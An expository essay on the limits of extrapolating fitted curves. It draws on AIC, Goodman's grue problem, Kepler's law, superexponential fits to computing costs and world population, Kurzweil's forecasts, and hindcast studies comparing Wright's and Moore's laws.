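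In *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference*, Myrvold and Harper (2002) give an example of a curve that scores well but extrapolates badly. They generate 100 data points, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1 and y scattered around the bell-shaped curve 10e^(−x²). They then fit the points with sums of a constant and sine and cosine waves. Five terms tend to give a good fit, and more terms lead to overfitting. But all the waves repeat after a distance of 2, so the fitted curve does too. At x = 2 it is back at its central height of about 10, while the true curve has fallen to 0.18. A thousand more points between −1 and 1 would improve the fit there but leave the forecast for x = 2 just as wrong.

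Myrvold and Harper add that even "interpolative" slightly overstates what AIC covers. AIC estimates how well a fit would predict a repeat of the same experiment, so if the data have a wide gap in the middle, the theorem does not cover predictions inside the gap either. They also note that AIC does not specify which families of curves to try, and that success can depend on choosing them well. In their example, someone who knew that the quantity faded away at a distance would not have used waves.

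### Goodman's problem

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a more general version of the difficulty in the 1950s. In Sober's telling, one hypothesis is that all emeralds are green, and its rival is that they are green until 2050 and blue afterwards. Every emerald observed so far fits both. The first hypothesis seems simpler because nothing changes. But the ranking reverses in a language where "grue" means green before 2050 or blue after, and "bleen" means blue before 2050 or green after. In that language the rival is simpler because emeralds are always grue, whereas under the first hypothesis they change from grue to bleen in 2050. Sober concludes that counting changes or words cannot settle which hypothesis is simpler until someone justifies the choice of language.

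*A Gruesome Problem for the Curve-Fitting Solution* (1997) uses this to argue that Forster and Sober's solution is subject to the problem it was meant to solve. There is a good reply to part of this argument. The number in Akaike's theorem is the dimension of a family of curves, which stays the same however the family is described, so AIC gives the family the same score in every vocabulary.

The reply does not help a forecaster, because rival families can have the same dimension and fit the data equally well. For example, exponential growth and exponential growth that stops at year 25 each have three parameters to fit: a starting level, a growth rate and a noise variance. The two fitted curves coincide through year 20, where the data end, so they have identical likelihoods and identical scores under AIC, AICc and BIC. If the doubling time is two years, their forecasts for year 40 differ by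 a factor of 181. Counting the stopping date as another adjustable parameter would add 2 to the rival's AIC, but that penalty corrects for the risk of fitting noise and does not measure how likely the growth is to stop.

Published forecasts have the same problem. Slate Star Codex's *The Guardian vs. Induction* (2014) criticises a newspaper article that treated a model's fit to past data as support for its prediction of a decline beginning around 2015. The blogger judged by eye that models with a soft landing and with endless growth fit the past data about equally well, so the data gave no reason to expect a decline in particular. The blogger considers the prediction as arbitrary as one of a "bearpocalypse" starting in the same year.

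Most people would choose steady growth over growth that stops in year 25, and they would usually be right, because they know of nothing due to happen that year. But this reason depends on knowledge about the technology. If engineers expected their current method to reach a physical limit in year 25, that knowledge would make a stop more plausible. Sober argues more generally that showing simplicity makes a hypothesis more plausible in a particular problem typically requires substantive empirical assumptions.

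### What a distant forecast assumes

Extending a curve from year 20 to year 40 assumes that the process behind the data stays the same. For example, no earlier fit to processor clock speed could have ruled out the 2004 break in the trend.

The functional form must also hold outside the observed range. In the logistic example, the process never changes, and the ceiling is part of the equation from the start. The exponential fails because it only approximates the lower part of the curve. A forecaster who correctly predicts that nothing will disrupt a technology can therefore still be wrong about its future by a factor of 11.

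Finally, the noise model has to be correct. The threshold for c and the bands in the table assume independent deviations of constant size. If deviations persist from year to year, 20 measurements contain less information about the trend than 20 independent ones, so a chance bend is more likely and the bands are too narrow. If the shocks are permanent, forecast errors also accumulate with the horizon. Koutsoyiannis, in *What are the conditions for valid extrapolation of statistical predictions?*, lists knowledge of how the variables depend on one another as a condition for valid statistical prediction.

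The data can only partly test these assumptions. Residuals that keep the same sign for years are evidence against independent noise or against the functional form. If the residuals look random, the assumptions have held so far, to within the precision of the measurements. The forecaster has to judge whether they will still hold in year 40 from knowledge of the mechanism.

### Why planetary orbits are different

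Astronomers do extend their laws far beyond the data, with great success. Kepler's third law makes a planet's orbital period T proportional to R^(3/2), where R is its average distance from the sun. Myrvold and Harper compare this law with a quartic polynomial,

T = a + bR + cR² + dR³ + eR⁴

fitted to the six planets from Mercury to Saturn. The polynomial fits better. A least-squares fit to their figures comes within about half a day of every planet's period, while Kepler's law, scaled to the Earth's orbit, misses Saturn's by about six weeks. Plain AIC prefers the polynomial by more than 20 units, although six points are too few to calculate AICc for a model of this size. If all future data were further measurements of the same six planets, Myrvold and Harper note, the polynomial would predict them more accurately.

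Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781, is about 19.2 times as far from the sun as the Earth and orbits it in 84 years. Kepler's law gives the correct period for that distance, but the polynomial gives about 170 years.

The law deserved more trust even before 1781, for reasons that its fit to the six periods does not capture. Newton showed that its exponent measures something physical. If periods grow as R^(3/2), the planets' accelerations towards the sun fall with the square of distance. He also found a separate way to measure the same relation. If an orbit turns by p degrees with each revolution, the force varies as distance raised to the power

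(360/(360 + p))² − 3

An orbit that does not turn has p = 0, which gives an exponent of −2, the inverse-square law again. This measurement uses the shape of a single orbit, whereas Kepler's law compares the periods of different planets, so the two could easily have given different results.

Each planet also provides an estimate of the acceleration at distances where no planet orbits. At a distance d it is

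(4π²R/T²) · (R/d)²

For d = 7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, between Jupiter and Saturn, Myrvold and Harper obtain six values between 0.8055 and 0.8120. The values agree to within 1%, although they come from planets with periods ranging from three months to 29 years. Myrvold and Harper justify extending the law to other distances by the conviction that all these measurements estimate one causal quantity, whereas the polynomial's coefficients do not represent such a quantity.

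Goodman's problem remains. The philosopher Howard Stein asked Harper how the evidence could count against a force that obeys the inverse-square law at the distances the six planets cover but behaves wildly everywhere else. Myrvold and Harper concede that AIC cannot reject such a rival. They answer that adopting it would mean losing the agreement among Newton's measurements without gaining a comparable set of agreeing measurements. This reason for preferring the inverse-square law does not depend on counting parameters, but it does not prove the rival false.

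AIC, BIC and ordinary cross-validation do not account for the third law, because it adds no adjustable parameters and concerns how the fitted values for different planets relate. Forster therefore proposes leaving out a whole planet and testing how well the others predict its ratio R³/T². A technology forecaster could similarly estimate a constant, such as the exponent φ in Sandberg's growth equation, from several technologies and test whether it predicts the value for one left out. Growth rates fail such a test badly, as the contrast between solar modules and coal shows. A trend fitted to one technology therefore usually lacks the independent support that Newton had, and its extension to year 40 depends much more on the choice of curve.

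## Superexponential fits to computing and world population, and what happened next

Two published extrapolations are now old enough to compare with later data. In 2011, Nagy and colleagues fitted superexponential curves to information technology data and extended them several decades into the future. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population that reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. Both fits described long records well, but later growth fell short of them.

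### Six records of information technology

Koh and Magee assembled the six series for storage, bandwidth and computing speed in 2006. They measured storage per unit of volume, bandwidth in kilobits per second and computing speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and adjusted the per-dollar versions for inflation. The bandwidth series runs from single cables to optical ones, and the computing series from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Five of the six series start in the nineteenth century.

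Koh and Magee fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series, which assumes a constant growth rate and independent noise. Nagy and colleagues examined the residuals and found that neither assumption held. They therefore added a shape parameter, λ, that lets the line bend:

log y(t) = (1/λ) · log(1 + λ(α + βt)) + ε(t)

Here y is performance, ε is the deviation from the trend, and α and β set the level and pace of growth. As λ approaches zero, the formula turns into α + βt, the ordinary exponential. When λ is 1, performance rises by a fixed amount each year, slower than exponential growth.

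A negative λ makes the trend hyperbolic. The expression inside the logarithm, 1 + λ(α + βt), then shrinks every year, and it reaches zero when α + βt equals −1/λ. Solving for t gives the singularity date:

t = −(α + 1/λ)/β

On that date the logarithm is minus infinity, and dividing it by a negative λ makes the level plus infinity.

Under this formula, the doubling time at any moment falls by a constant 0.693 times the absolute value of λ each year. If λ is −0.1 and performance is currently doubling every two years, the doubling time falls by about 0.07 years per year and reaches zero in 29 years. This corresponds to a φ of 1.1 in Sandberg's growth equation, since φ equals 1 − λ.

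Nagy and colleagues also allowed for noise that is correlated over time. In their model, the correlation between the deviations in two years is exp(−d/ρ), where d is the number of years between them and ρ is a decay time estimated from the data. If one machine is ahead of the trend, the next few record-holders are likely to be ahead too, so the fit does not count each point as independent evidence of a bend. They tried three other patterns of correlation and kept this one because it had the highest likelihood.

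The estimate of λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series. A constant growth rate therefore describes these long records poorly, even after allowing for persistent noise.

The paper describes the uncertainties in the singularity dates as much too large for any meaningful timing. An error in λ that hardly changes the fit can move the date by decades. With the two-year doubling time from the example above, a λ of −0.05 puts the singularity 58 years away, and a λ of −0.15 puts it 19 years away.

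### What the scores left undecided

Rejecting the exponential in favour of a hyperbola leaves open whether other accelerating curves would fit just as well. The study therefore also fitted a double exponential and a piecewise exponential with one break, using the same noise model and estimating the date of the break from the data. Including two for the noise, the plain exponential has four parameters, the hyperbola (called a power function in the study) and the double exponential have five each, and the piecewise exponential has six.

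AIC and BIC gave similar results, and Nagy and colleagues preferred BIC because it penalises extra parameters more heavily. Despite its extra parameter, the piecewise exponential had a better BIC than the power function in five of the six series, all except bandwidth measured without cost. The double exponential did worse than the power function in four of the six. Nagy and colleagues judged these differences much too small to rank the three accelerating forms. They rejected the plain exponential in favour of the piecewise one in every series, but such a test rejects the simpler model too easily when the analyst has searched for the date of the break.

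More than a century of data could not settle whether the doubling time is still shrinking, which is the question that matters most to a forecaster. Under the piecewise curve, the doubling time shortened once and then stayed constant, while under the power function it will keep shrinking until something breaks the trend.

The authors called their curves simplified descriptions of past performance that might not predict the future. They thought the double exponential could still turn out to forecast best, even though it ranked third. The same group was already working on out-of-sample tests, which it published in 2013.

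An appendix to the study offers a possible mechanism for the power function. In this model, an innovation requires many separate advances and is complete only when the last one arrives. If the arrival times are sufficiently independent, the completion date usually follows one of three extreme-value distributions, the standard distributions for the largest of many random quantities. The appendix shows that if the costs of independent technologies add up, unit cost must be proportional to −log F(t), where F(t) is the probability that the innovation is complete by year t. Performance, the inverse of unit cost, then follows exactly the formula fitted in the study. A negative λ corresponds to the distribution with a latest possible completion date, which is the singularity.

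This derivation gives the formula a rationale but only a weak reason to extrapolate it, because it also produces exponential growth when λ is zero and slower growth when λ is positive. The sign of λ can only be determined from the data, so the theory does not independently support the acceleration.

### The break in computing around the Second World War

Another history of computing makes a sudden jump look plausible. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated speed and cost for 253 devices, starting with calculation by hand. He rated the earliest machines by the time needed to add numbers, and modern ones by a set of demanding benchmark programs. Linking such different measures could have introduced a large drift, so he checked the result by having a personal computer carry out long runs of simple additions and multiplications. The computer was 470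 billion times as fast as a person on this test and 410 billion times as fast on his linked index, so the index had not drifted far.

His growth rates are logarithmic, so dividing 0.693 by them gives doubling times:

| Period | Annual growth in computations per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1940s | about 3% | about 23 years |
| 1945–1980 | 37% | 1.9 years |
| The 1970s alone | 22% | 3.2 years |
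| After 1980, to 2006 | 64% | 1.1 years |

The most likely date for the break is 1944, although the evidence for it is not clearly stronger than for neighbouring years. Nordhaus found a second significant acceleration starting in 1985.

A smooth curve fitted to such a history would spread the wartime jump over many decades and then extend it as if it were a lasting process. The slowdown of the 1970s is also hard to capture with any of the forms that Nagy and colleagues fitted, because growth never slows under the power function or the double exponential, and the piecewise curve allows only one change. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown and left the question open. The slowdown shows that the growth rate of computing could fall for a decade or more and then recover, well before anybody worried about the physical limits of chips.

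There is much less evidence for the slow early period than for the rest. Nordhaus found only 12 technologies from before 1940 with reasonably reliable data on both price and performance, and estimates for some early machines differ by a factor of three. But a factor of three is small compared with a total improvement in the trillions. It could shift the date or sharpness of the break but could hardly turn growth of 3% a year into growth of 37%.

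Nagy and colleagues knew of this result and declined to interpret their estimated breaks as technological revolutions. They quoted the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that anyone who picks the segments of a trend by hand can tell almost any story with them.

### Processors and storage after 2005

If the doubling time had kept shrinking, the price of computing should have fallen even faster after 2005. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) matched benchmark scores for central processing units (CPUs) to their prices. They also used price and performance data for graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations in parallel and now run most machine learning. They estimated a separate rate of price decline for each of three periods, with the breaks fixed in advance at 2005 and 2015.

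Their published rates look like ordinary percentages but are base-10 logarithms multiplied by 100. A "9%" decline therefore means that cost falls by about 19% a year. Converted into halving times, the results are:

| Period | CPUs | GPUs | Both, assuming fast adoption of GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 1.5 years | – | 1.5 years |
| 2005–2015 | 3.4 years | 2.1 years (from 2006) | 3.3 years |
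| 2015–2022 | 21 years | 3.7 years | 3.6 years |

The 21-year halving time exaggerates the slowdown. It averages four benchmarks, and on one of them, the speed of a single floating-point task, computing became more expensive after 2015. Without that benchmark, the halving time is just under eight years. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand for chips suited to AI and similar work may have raised prices, and that supply problems during the pandemic worsened the slowdown, which had already begun.

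It is less clear when the slowdown started. In their abstract, they date it to the mid-2010s "but not earlier", yet their estimates show a statistically significant slowing after 2005 on three of the four CPU benchmarks. In *Twenty first century progress in computing*, a summary of the same work, Hampton (2023) mentions a slight slowdown around 2010. The dates differ partly because different measures slowed at different times. Growth in the speed at which a processor finishes one task began to slow around 2005, while the number of tasks it could complete in a given time kept growing at its earlier pace until about 2015, as manufacturers added more cores.

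The first change has a physical cause. For decades, smaller transistors used less power, so engineers could double the number on a chip without making it hotter. This relation, known as Dennard scaling, ended around 2004, and heat then stopped clock speeds from rising.

Other studies found steadier progress. Rieber and a co-author extended Koh and Magee's series for MIPS per dollar with newer machines and concluded in 2014 that the trend was still exponential. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, estimated that the cost of computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, with a possible slowdown near the end. The studies differ on whether progress held steady or slowed before 2015, but none found that it was still accelerating.

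Progress in data storage also slowed. Rieber and a co-author report that the price of hard-disk capacity had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose, and by 2014 they had not resumed their earlier decline. The cost of SRAM, a fast type of computer memory, had already been falling more slowly since 1990. These records are shorter than those behind the 2011 study, and three flat years after a disaster do not prove a permanent change, but both slowdowns are the opposite of what the superexponential curves implied.

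A hyperbola or a double exponential fitted to the cost of computing would have forecast a halving time that kept shrinking from its level in the early 2000s, and a piecewise exponential would have held the recent rate constant. All three would have predicted faster improvement than the table shows for CPUs and GPUs. Of the four forms, the plain exponential had by far the worst fit to the past, but it might have come closest to the later growth rate. In Nordhaus's data, the average growth rate from 1850 to 2006 was around 20% a year, a doubling time of about three and a half years, which is close to the post-2005 halving times in the last column of the table.

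That match is partly luck, because the average mixes the slow decades before the war with the fast ones after it. A straight line through the whole record would also have started too low in 2006. Still, the comparison shows that the curve with the worst fit to past data can give the closest prediction of the next growth rate.

The comparison is imperfect because the 2011 study used record-setting machines, whereas Coyle and Hampton averaged over the systems that manufacturers submitted for testing. A record series reflects the best new kind of chip immediately, so it may have slowed less than these averages.

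### Kurzweil's dated forecast

Kurzweil's double exponential allows a more direct test because he attached dates to it. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he fitted this curve to the number of calculations per second that $1,000 could buy:

log₁₀ S = 6 · 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The formula gives a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. Kurzweil estimated that simulating the functions of a human brain would take 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He used the formula to forecast that this capacity would cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037.

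Kurzweil chose a double exponential over a hyperbola partly for theoretical reasons. He supposed that knowledge W grows faster as it accumulates, with an additional boost from network effects. He argued that if the value of a network with n users is proportional to n log n, the growth of knowledge contains a term W log W, which produces a double exponential. The engineer Bob Metcalfe had proposed n², and a growth rate proportional to W² would have produced a hyperbola with a singularity. Kurzweil thought n² overstated the network's value, since doubling the internet does not double its value to each user.

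A much smaller change to Kurzweil's growth law would also produce a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) tabulates how a quantity A behaves when it grows at a rate f(A). If f(A) is A log A, A grows double exponentially and stays finite at every date, but if f(A) is A (log A)², A becomes infinite at a finite date. Nobody could measure how knowledge feeds back on itself precisely enough to tell these two laws apart. Kurzweil also found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, but the eventual failure of a hyperbola would not make the double exponential right.

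The forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* claims that the trend had continued "essentially unabated" to 2023. By the post's own figures, the AMD RX 7600, a $270 graphics card, delivers about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second per $1,000. The curve gives 1.1 × 10¹⁶ for 2023, about 135 times as much. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, came within a factor of about 80 of the curve at low numerical precision.

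The two statements are compatible because of the chart's scale. The curve rises by a factor of 10²¹ from 1900 to 2023, so a 135-fold shortfall takes up only a tenth of the plot's height. The gap looks small, even though the RX 7600 only matches the curve's value for 2016.

How late the forecast is depends on what counts as a calculation. A commenter on the post pointed out that the Nvidia RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card, has special units for multiplying matrices, which reach 661 trillion operations per second at low precision, or twice that for matrices with many zeros. Counting them narrows the shortfall to a factor of between 13 and 26, a delay of about four years. But these units perform only one type of calculation, and Kurzweil's data came from general-purpose machines. A delay of four to seven years after 18 years is not a complete failure, and a 2005 forecast of no progress would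 have been far more wrong. Under the double exponential, however, doubling times should have kept shrinking.

Another commenter, a former chip designer, tested that claim with a published list of the cheapest computing systems. Starting in 1997, the first 100-fold improvement in performance per dollar took six years, the second took nine, and the third took eleven. Kurzweil's curve predicts about eight years, then a little over seven, then less than seven. The list contains only a few systems, and they differ in kind, but the intervals lengthened instead of shortening.

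The post's author replies that a short recent window captures only the S-curve of one technology, and that a successor will bring progress back to the long-run curve. Successors have arrived before, and GPUs are one. But in Coyle and Hampton's combined index, the halving time is still more than twice as long as in 2000–2005, even when the weight on GPUs rises to 50% by the end. A double exponential requires each successor to improve faster than the last, not just to keep progress going.

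The post forecast an improvement of very roughly 1,000-fold between 2023 and 2030 on the superexponential trend, compared with 10-fold on an exponential one. Kurzweil's formula itself gives about 260-fold over those years. The author describes the curve fit as eyeballed and says the numbers depend heavily on its details.

### A hyperbola for world population

Von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published their population forecast in *Science* under the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They fitted estimates reaching back about two thousand years with

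N(t) = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the simplest hyperbola. The decimal 0.87 corresponds to the middle of November. Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition*, recount that the three authors did not expect an infinite population. They predicted the end of humankind through crowding so extreme that people would be crushed to death.

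The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, rounded to the nearest hundred million:

| Year | Population on the hyperbola | Actual population | Growth rate on the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% |
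| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% |
| Start of 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion | over 100% |

For forty years the forecast did surprisingly well. The real population was larger than the curve predicted until the mid-1990s, and in 2000 the forecast was only about 11% too high. By 2010 it was more than 50% too high, and by 2020 it was more than three times the real figure. In October 2026, a few weeks before the singularity date, the world population is about 8.3 billion.

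The growth rate showed the hyperbola failing about two decades before the population level did. Growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year and has since fallen below 1%. From about the mid-1970s the population grew more slowly than the hyperbola required, but its level stayed above the curve for another twenty years because it had started above it. Constant growth at the 1950s rate, a little under 2%, would have put today's population at around 10 billion, which is about a fifth too high but far closer than the hyperbola.

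### Why the population feedback ended

The hyperbola had a plausible mechanism behind it. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, describe a model by the economist Michael Kremer. It starts from two assumptions:

- More people produce more ideas, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population.
- Any gain in output turns into additional people, so income per person stays constant.

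Technology then grows in step with population, and the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself. This is Sandberg's equation with φ = 2, which gives the simplest hyperbola. Kremer tested the central prediction with population estimates going back to one million BC and found that the growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to population.

The second assumption stopped being true. As people grew richer they had fewer children, so higher output raised incomes instead of population, even as technology continued to advance. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* offers a possible evolutionary explanation: having many children is a good strategy when life is dangerous, but when it becomes safer, parents do better by investing in long and healthy lives for a few. The formula had no term for family size, and a good fit to two thousand years of totals could not show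 that higher output would soon stop raising population.

*Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* suggests that hyperbolic growth may have moved from population to "human potential" and to technology. This is possible but hard to test, since the paper concedes that human potential is difficult to quantify. If an analyst can switch to a different quantity after a forecast fails, no outcome counts against the hyperbola. Testing the claim would require a measure fixed in advance, and the computing data after 2005 do not favour the claim.

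### How stable are the fitted dates?

If a trend follows one hyperbola, forecasters in different centuries should arrive at about the same singularity date. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, an essay on world economic growth, asserts that a Roman, a medieval Burgundian and a Victorian Englishman who extrapolated the data of their own times would all have predicted a singularity in the early twenty-first century.

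*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) reports the reverse, citing an earlier analysis in which the fitted date varies substantially with the last observation. A fit to data up to the year 800, in Charlemagne's time, would have predicted a singularity 300 years ahead, and a fit to data up to Napoleon's time would have predicted one only 30 years ahead. Both dates passed without a singularity. The two sources cannot both be right about the same series, and the second is more convincing because it relies on the results of actual fits. According to the 2024 paper, the long gaps between early observations can also make the uncertainty about the date very wide.

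Fits to nearly the same population history also disagree. Johansen and Sornette obtain an exponent of about 1.9 where von Foerster found 0.99, and their singularity falls around 2052 instead of 2026. A steeper curve with a later singularity can fit much the same history, so the data don't determine the exponent or the date well. Johansen and Sornette also mention economist Robin Hanson's description of world production as the sum of three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry. In that account, each acceleration is a change from one steady growth rate to another, and the formula has no singularity. Nagy and colleagues found the same ambiguity in computing, where the piecewise exponential and the power function fitted about equally well.

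Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales defend the hyperbola much as Sandberg does, as a model that stops applying before its singularity date. They interpret a hyperbolic trend as a warning that the system must change its behaviour by then. They count world population as a success for this view because its growth changed course long before the singularity date of 2026.

The argument that the trend must end is sound, but it is weak as a forecast. Population growth stopped following the hyperbola about half a century before the singularity date, and it did so because families became smaller, not because of the catastrophe von Foerster had expected. A forecaster who knew only that something would change by 2026 could not have known when or in which direction.

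### World output and a model with random shocks

World economic output has a similar history. According to *1960*, its doubling time shrank for millennia until around 1960. Population growth peaked in the same decade, as one would expect from Kremer's mechanism if ideas depend on the number of people.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits world output since 10,000 BC with a growth equation like Sandberg's, plus random shocks with lasting effects, so an unusually good century raises output in all later ones. The model produces a range of possible futures instead of a single curve, and its median date for infinite output is 2047. Roodman regards the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out, not as a literal prediction.

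He also tested the model on each observation by fitting it only to earlier data, calculating the predicted range of outcomes, and recording where in that range the actual figure fell. If the model were right, the results would be scattered evenly across the range, with no pattern over time. But growth was repeatedly near the top of the range during the Industrial Revolution and low in the range in recent decades. The errors persisted from one observation to the next, although the model assumes that its shocks are independent. Adding randomness let the forecasts better reflect uncertainty, but they were still too low when growth accelerated and too high after the acceleration stopped.

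## What tests on withheld data have found

Roodman tested his growth model with a hindcast, which means fitting a model to data up to a past date and comparing its forecast with what followed. This is closer to real forecasting than AIC and BIC, which score a curve on the same data used to fit it. Hindcasts of technology costs have mostly favoured simple curves, but the records are too short to test forecasts many decades ahead.

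### How a rolling-origin hindcast works

The origin of a forecast is the last year whose data the forecaster may use. Some studies use a single origin. Meade and Islam's *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995), for example, compared 17 growth curves on 25 series of telephone penetration from 15 countries, and scored them over the last 10 or 11 years. One unusual decade can decide a test like this. A rolling-origin hindcast spreads the risk by repeating the exercise from many past years:

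1. Choose an early origin, such as year 5 of a 20-year record, and fit the curve only to the data up to that year.
2. Extend the fitted curve to every later year of the record.
3. For each of those years, record the log error, which is the logarithm of the forecast minus the logarithm of the actual value. With natural logarithms, an error of 0.69 means that the forecast was twice as high as it should have been.
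4. Move the origin forward by one year, fit the curve again, and repeat until no later year is left.

The forecaster then groups the errors by horizon. Because they measure ratios, errors for beer and for transistors are comparable.

A 20-year record with a first origin in year 5 yields 120 forecasts. Fifteen reach one year ahead, six reach ten years, and one reaches fifteen. More than half reach five years or less, so an average over all 120 mostly measures short-range accuracy. The forecaster must choose the functional form again at every origin, using only the data up to that year.

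### Why randomly withheld years leak the future

In many fields, researchers split their data at random into several groups and predict each group from the others. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the subject, explains that this is awkward for time series because neighbouring values usually depend on each other and a real forecast cannot use future values to predict earlier ones.

A simple case shows the size of the leak. Suppose that the logarithm of a technology's cost or performance changes by a known average amount each year, plus a random shock of typical size s that permanently changes the level. If the forecaster withholds year 12 but keeps years 11 and 13, her best estimate is the midpoint of those two values, with a typical error of 0.71s. The typical error is s for a forecast one year beyond the data and 3.2s for a forecast ten years beyond it. The test on year 12 would understate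 the ten-year error by a factor of 4.5.

Leave-one-out cross-validation has the same defect. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, call it overly optimistic when the task is to predict the future, because later observations influence the predictions of earlier ones. The alternative is leave-future-out cross-validation, which predicts each value only from the values before it. For a horizon of h years and a record of n years, *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) gives a score equivalent to

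Σ log p(y_(t+h) | y₁, …, y_t), summed over t from the first origin to n − h

Here p is the probability density that the model, fitted to data up to year t, gives to the value that occurred h years later. The origins roll forward exactly as in the hindcast above, but this score also depends on the width of the error band. A forecast that is wrong by a factor of three is penalised lightly if its band was wide and heavily if it was narrow.

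### Why overlapping errors are hard to test

One curve may have smaller hindcast errors than another just by luck. Economists often check for this with the Diebold-Mariano test, published in 1995. For each forecast, they subtract one method's loss, such as its squared error, from the other's. They then divide the average difference by its standard error.

The standard error is hard to estimate because the forecasts overlap. A ten-year forecast made in 1990 shares nine of its years with one made in 1991, so a surprise in 1995 affects both. Six overlapping ten-year forecasts from a 20-year record therefore contain little more information than one. The test can allow for this by adding the estimated covariances between forecasts made up to nine years apart. But Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) show in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*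 that this variance estimate is often negative when a small sample contains forecasts several steps ahead.

In the 20-year example, the estimate is useless because the estimated variance is always zero, whatever the data. Six forecasts provide covariances only for gaps of one to five years, and when the forecaster adds the sample covariances for every possible gap, they cancel exactly. Testing long-range forecasts therefore requires either very long records or data from many technologies at once.

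### Six laws and 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) combined inflation-adjusted yearly unit costs for 62 technologies in chemicals, hardware, energy and a mixed group that included beer. The records were 10 to 39 years long. A technology qualified if it kept the same functional unit throughout and had at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production data.

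The study compared six proposed laws. Each is a straight-line formula for the logarithm of cost, but the laws differ in which variables they use to predict it. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 in a study of aeroplane costs, uses cumulative production, the total number of units made so far. The theory is that producers learn by making things. Goddard's law uses annual production instead, on the theory that costs fall because of economies of scale.

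| Law | Predictors | Result of the hindcast |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best forecasts overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production one year earlier | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Date | Close behind Wright, slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worst at short horizons |
| Sinclair-Klepper-Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | Worse at long horizons |
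| Nordhaus | Date and cumulative production | Dropped because of large, inconsistent errors |

Nagy and colleagues ran a rolling-origin hindcast for each technology and law, fitting by ordinary least squares. Because the errors overlapped, they built a statistical model of the errors. The model allows errors from nearby origins or target years to resemble each other, and it treats each technology as a random variation on a common pattern. It covers five laws and 62 technologies with only 16 parameters.

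They found that the root error, which is the square root of the absolute log error, grew roughly in a straight line with the forecast horizon, by about 0.025 a year. The abstract gives this as 2.5%. If the root error starts at 0.20, it reaches 0.45 after ten years. Squaring these values gives log errors of 0.04 and 0.20, which in base-10 logarithms correspond to misses of about 10% and 60%.

The differences between the laws were small, about a tenth of those between technologies, so a forecaster would gain more from knowing how predictable a technology is than from choosing between Wright and Moore. Wright's narrow lead also depends on knowing future cumulative production, which a forecaster does not. Moore's law needs only the date, but anyone using Wright's law for a future year has to forecast production as well, which would add error.

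Production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology, which explains why the two laws performed similarly. Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that exponential growth in production makes them equivalent. Solar production, for example, was doubling about every three years. A cost that falls by 10% a year falls by 27% over three years, so "10% a year" and "27% per doubling of production" describe the same history. The two laws' forecasts would diverge if production grew faster. With a doubling every two years, Wright's law would predict that costs fall by almost 15% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 10%. The 62 records contain too few such changes to show which law would be right.

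The near-equivalence also suggests how the Nordhaus model could fit so well and forecast so badly. If production doubles every three years, the date and the logarithm of cumulative production carry almost the same information. A regression can then attribute the whole 10% yearly decline in costs to time, or it can fit equally well with costs that rise by 43% a year with time and fall by 75% with each doubling of production. If production slows to a doubling every four years, the first version still predicts a decline of 10% a year, but the second predicts that costs will rise by 1% a year.

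Nagy and colleagues call a good in-sample fit combined with poor forecasts a sign of overfitting. They suspect the same cause for the long-range errors of the Sinclair-Klepper-Cohen model, which also has one more parameter than Wright's law. AIC would add only two points for that parameter, because its penalty does not account for the forecast errors it can cause outside the observed range.

### S-curves and forecasting competitions

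The laws in the 2013 study contain no ceiling, so its results provide little evidence about S-curves. Meade and Islam, in *Technological Forecasting* (1998), list 29 models for S-curves and divide them into three classes by the timing of the inflection point, where absolute growth is fastest. The inflection comes at 50% of the ceiling in a logistic curve and at 37% in a Gompertz curve, which is asymmetric. A forecaster who has just observed the inflection would therefore put the ceiling at 2 times the current level with a logistic curve and at 2.7 times with a Gompertz curve.

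Meade and Islam tested model selection on simulated data, judging models by fit and stability. They found it easier to identify a class of possible models than the single best one, so they turned to combining forecasts. Combining is sensible when the candidates' estimated ceilings differ by a third, but a combination of S-curves still assumes that a ceiling exists.

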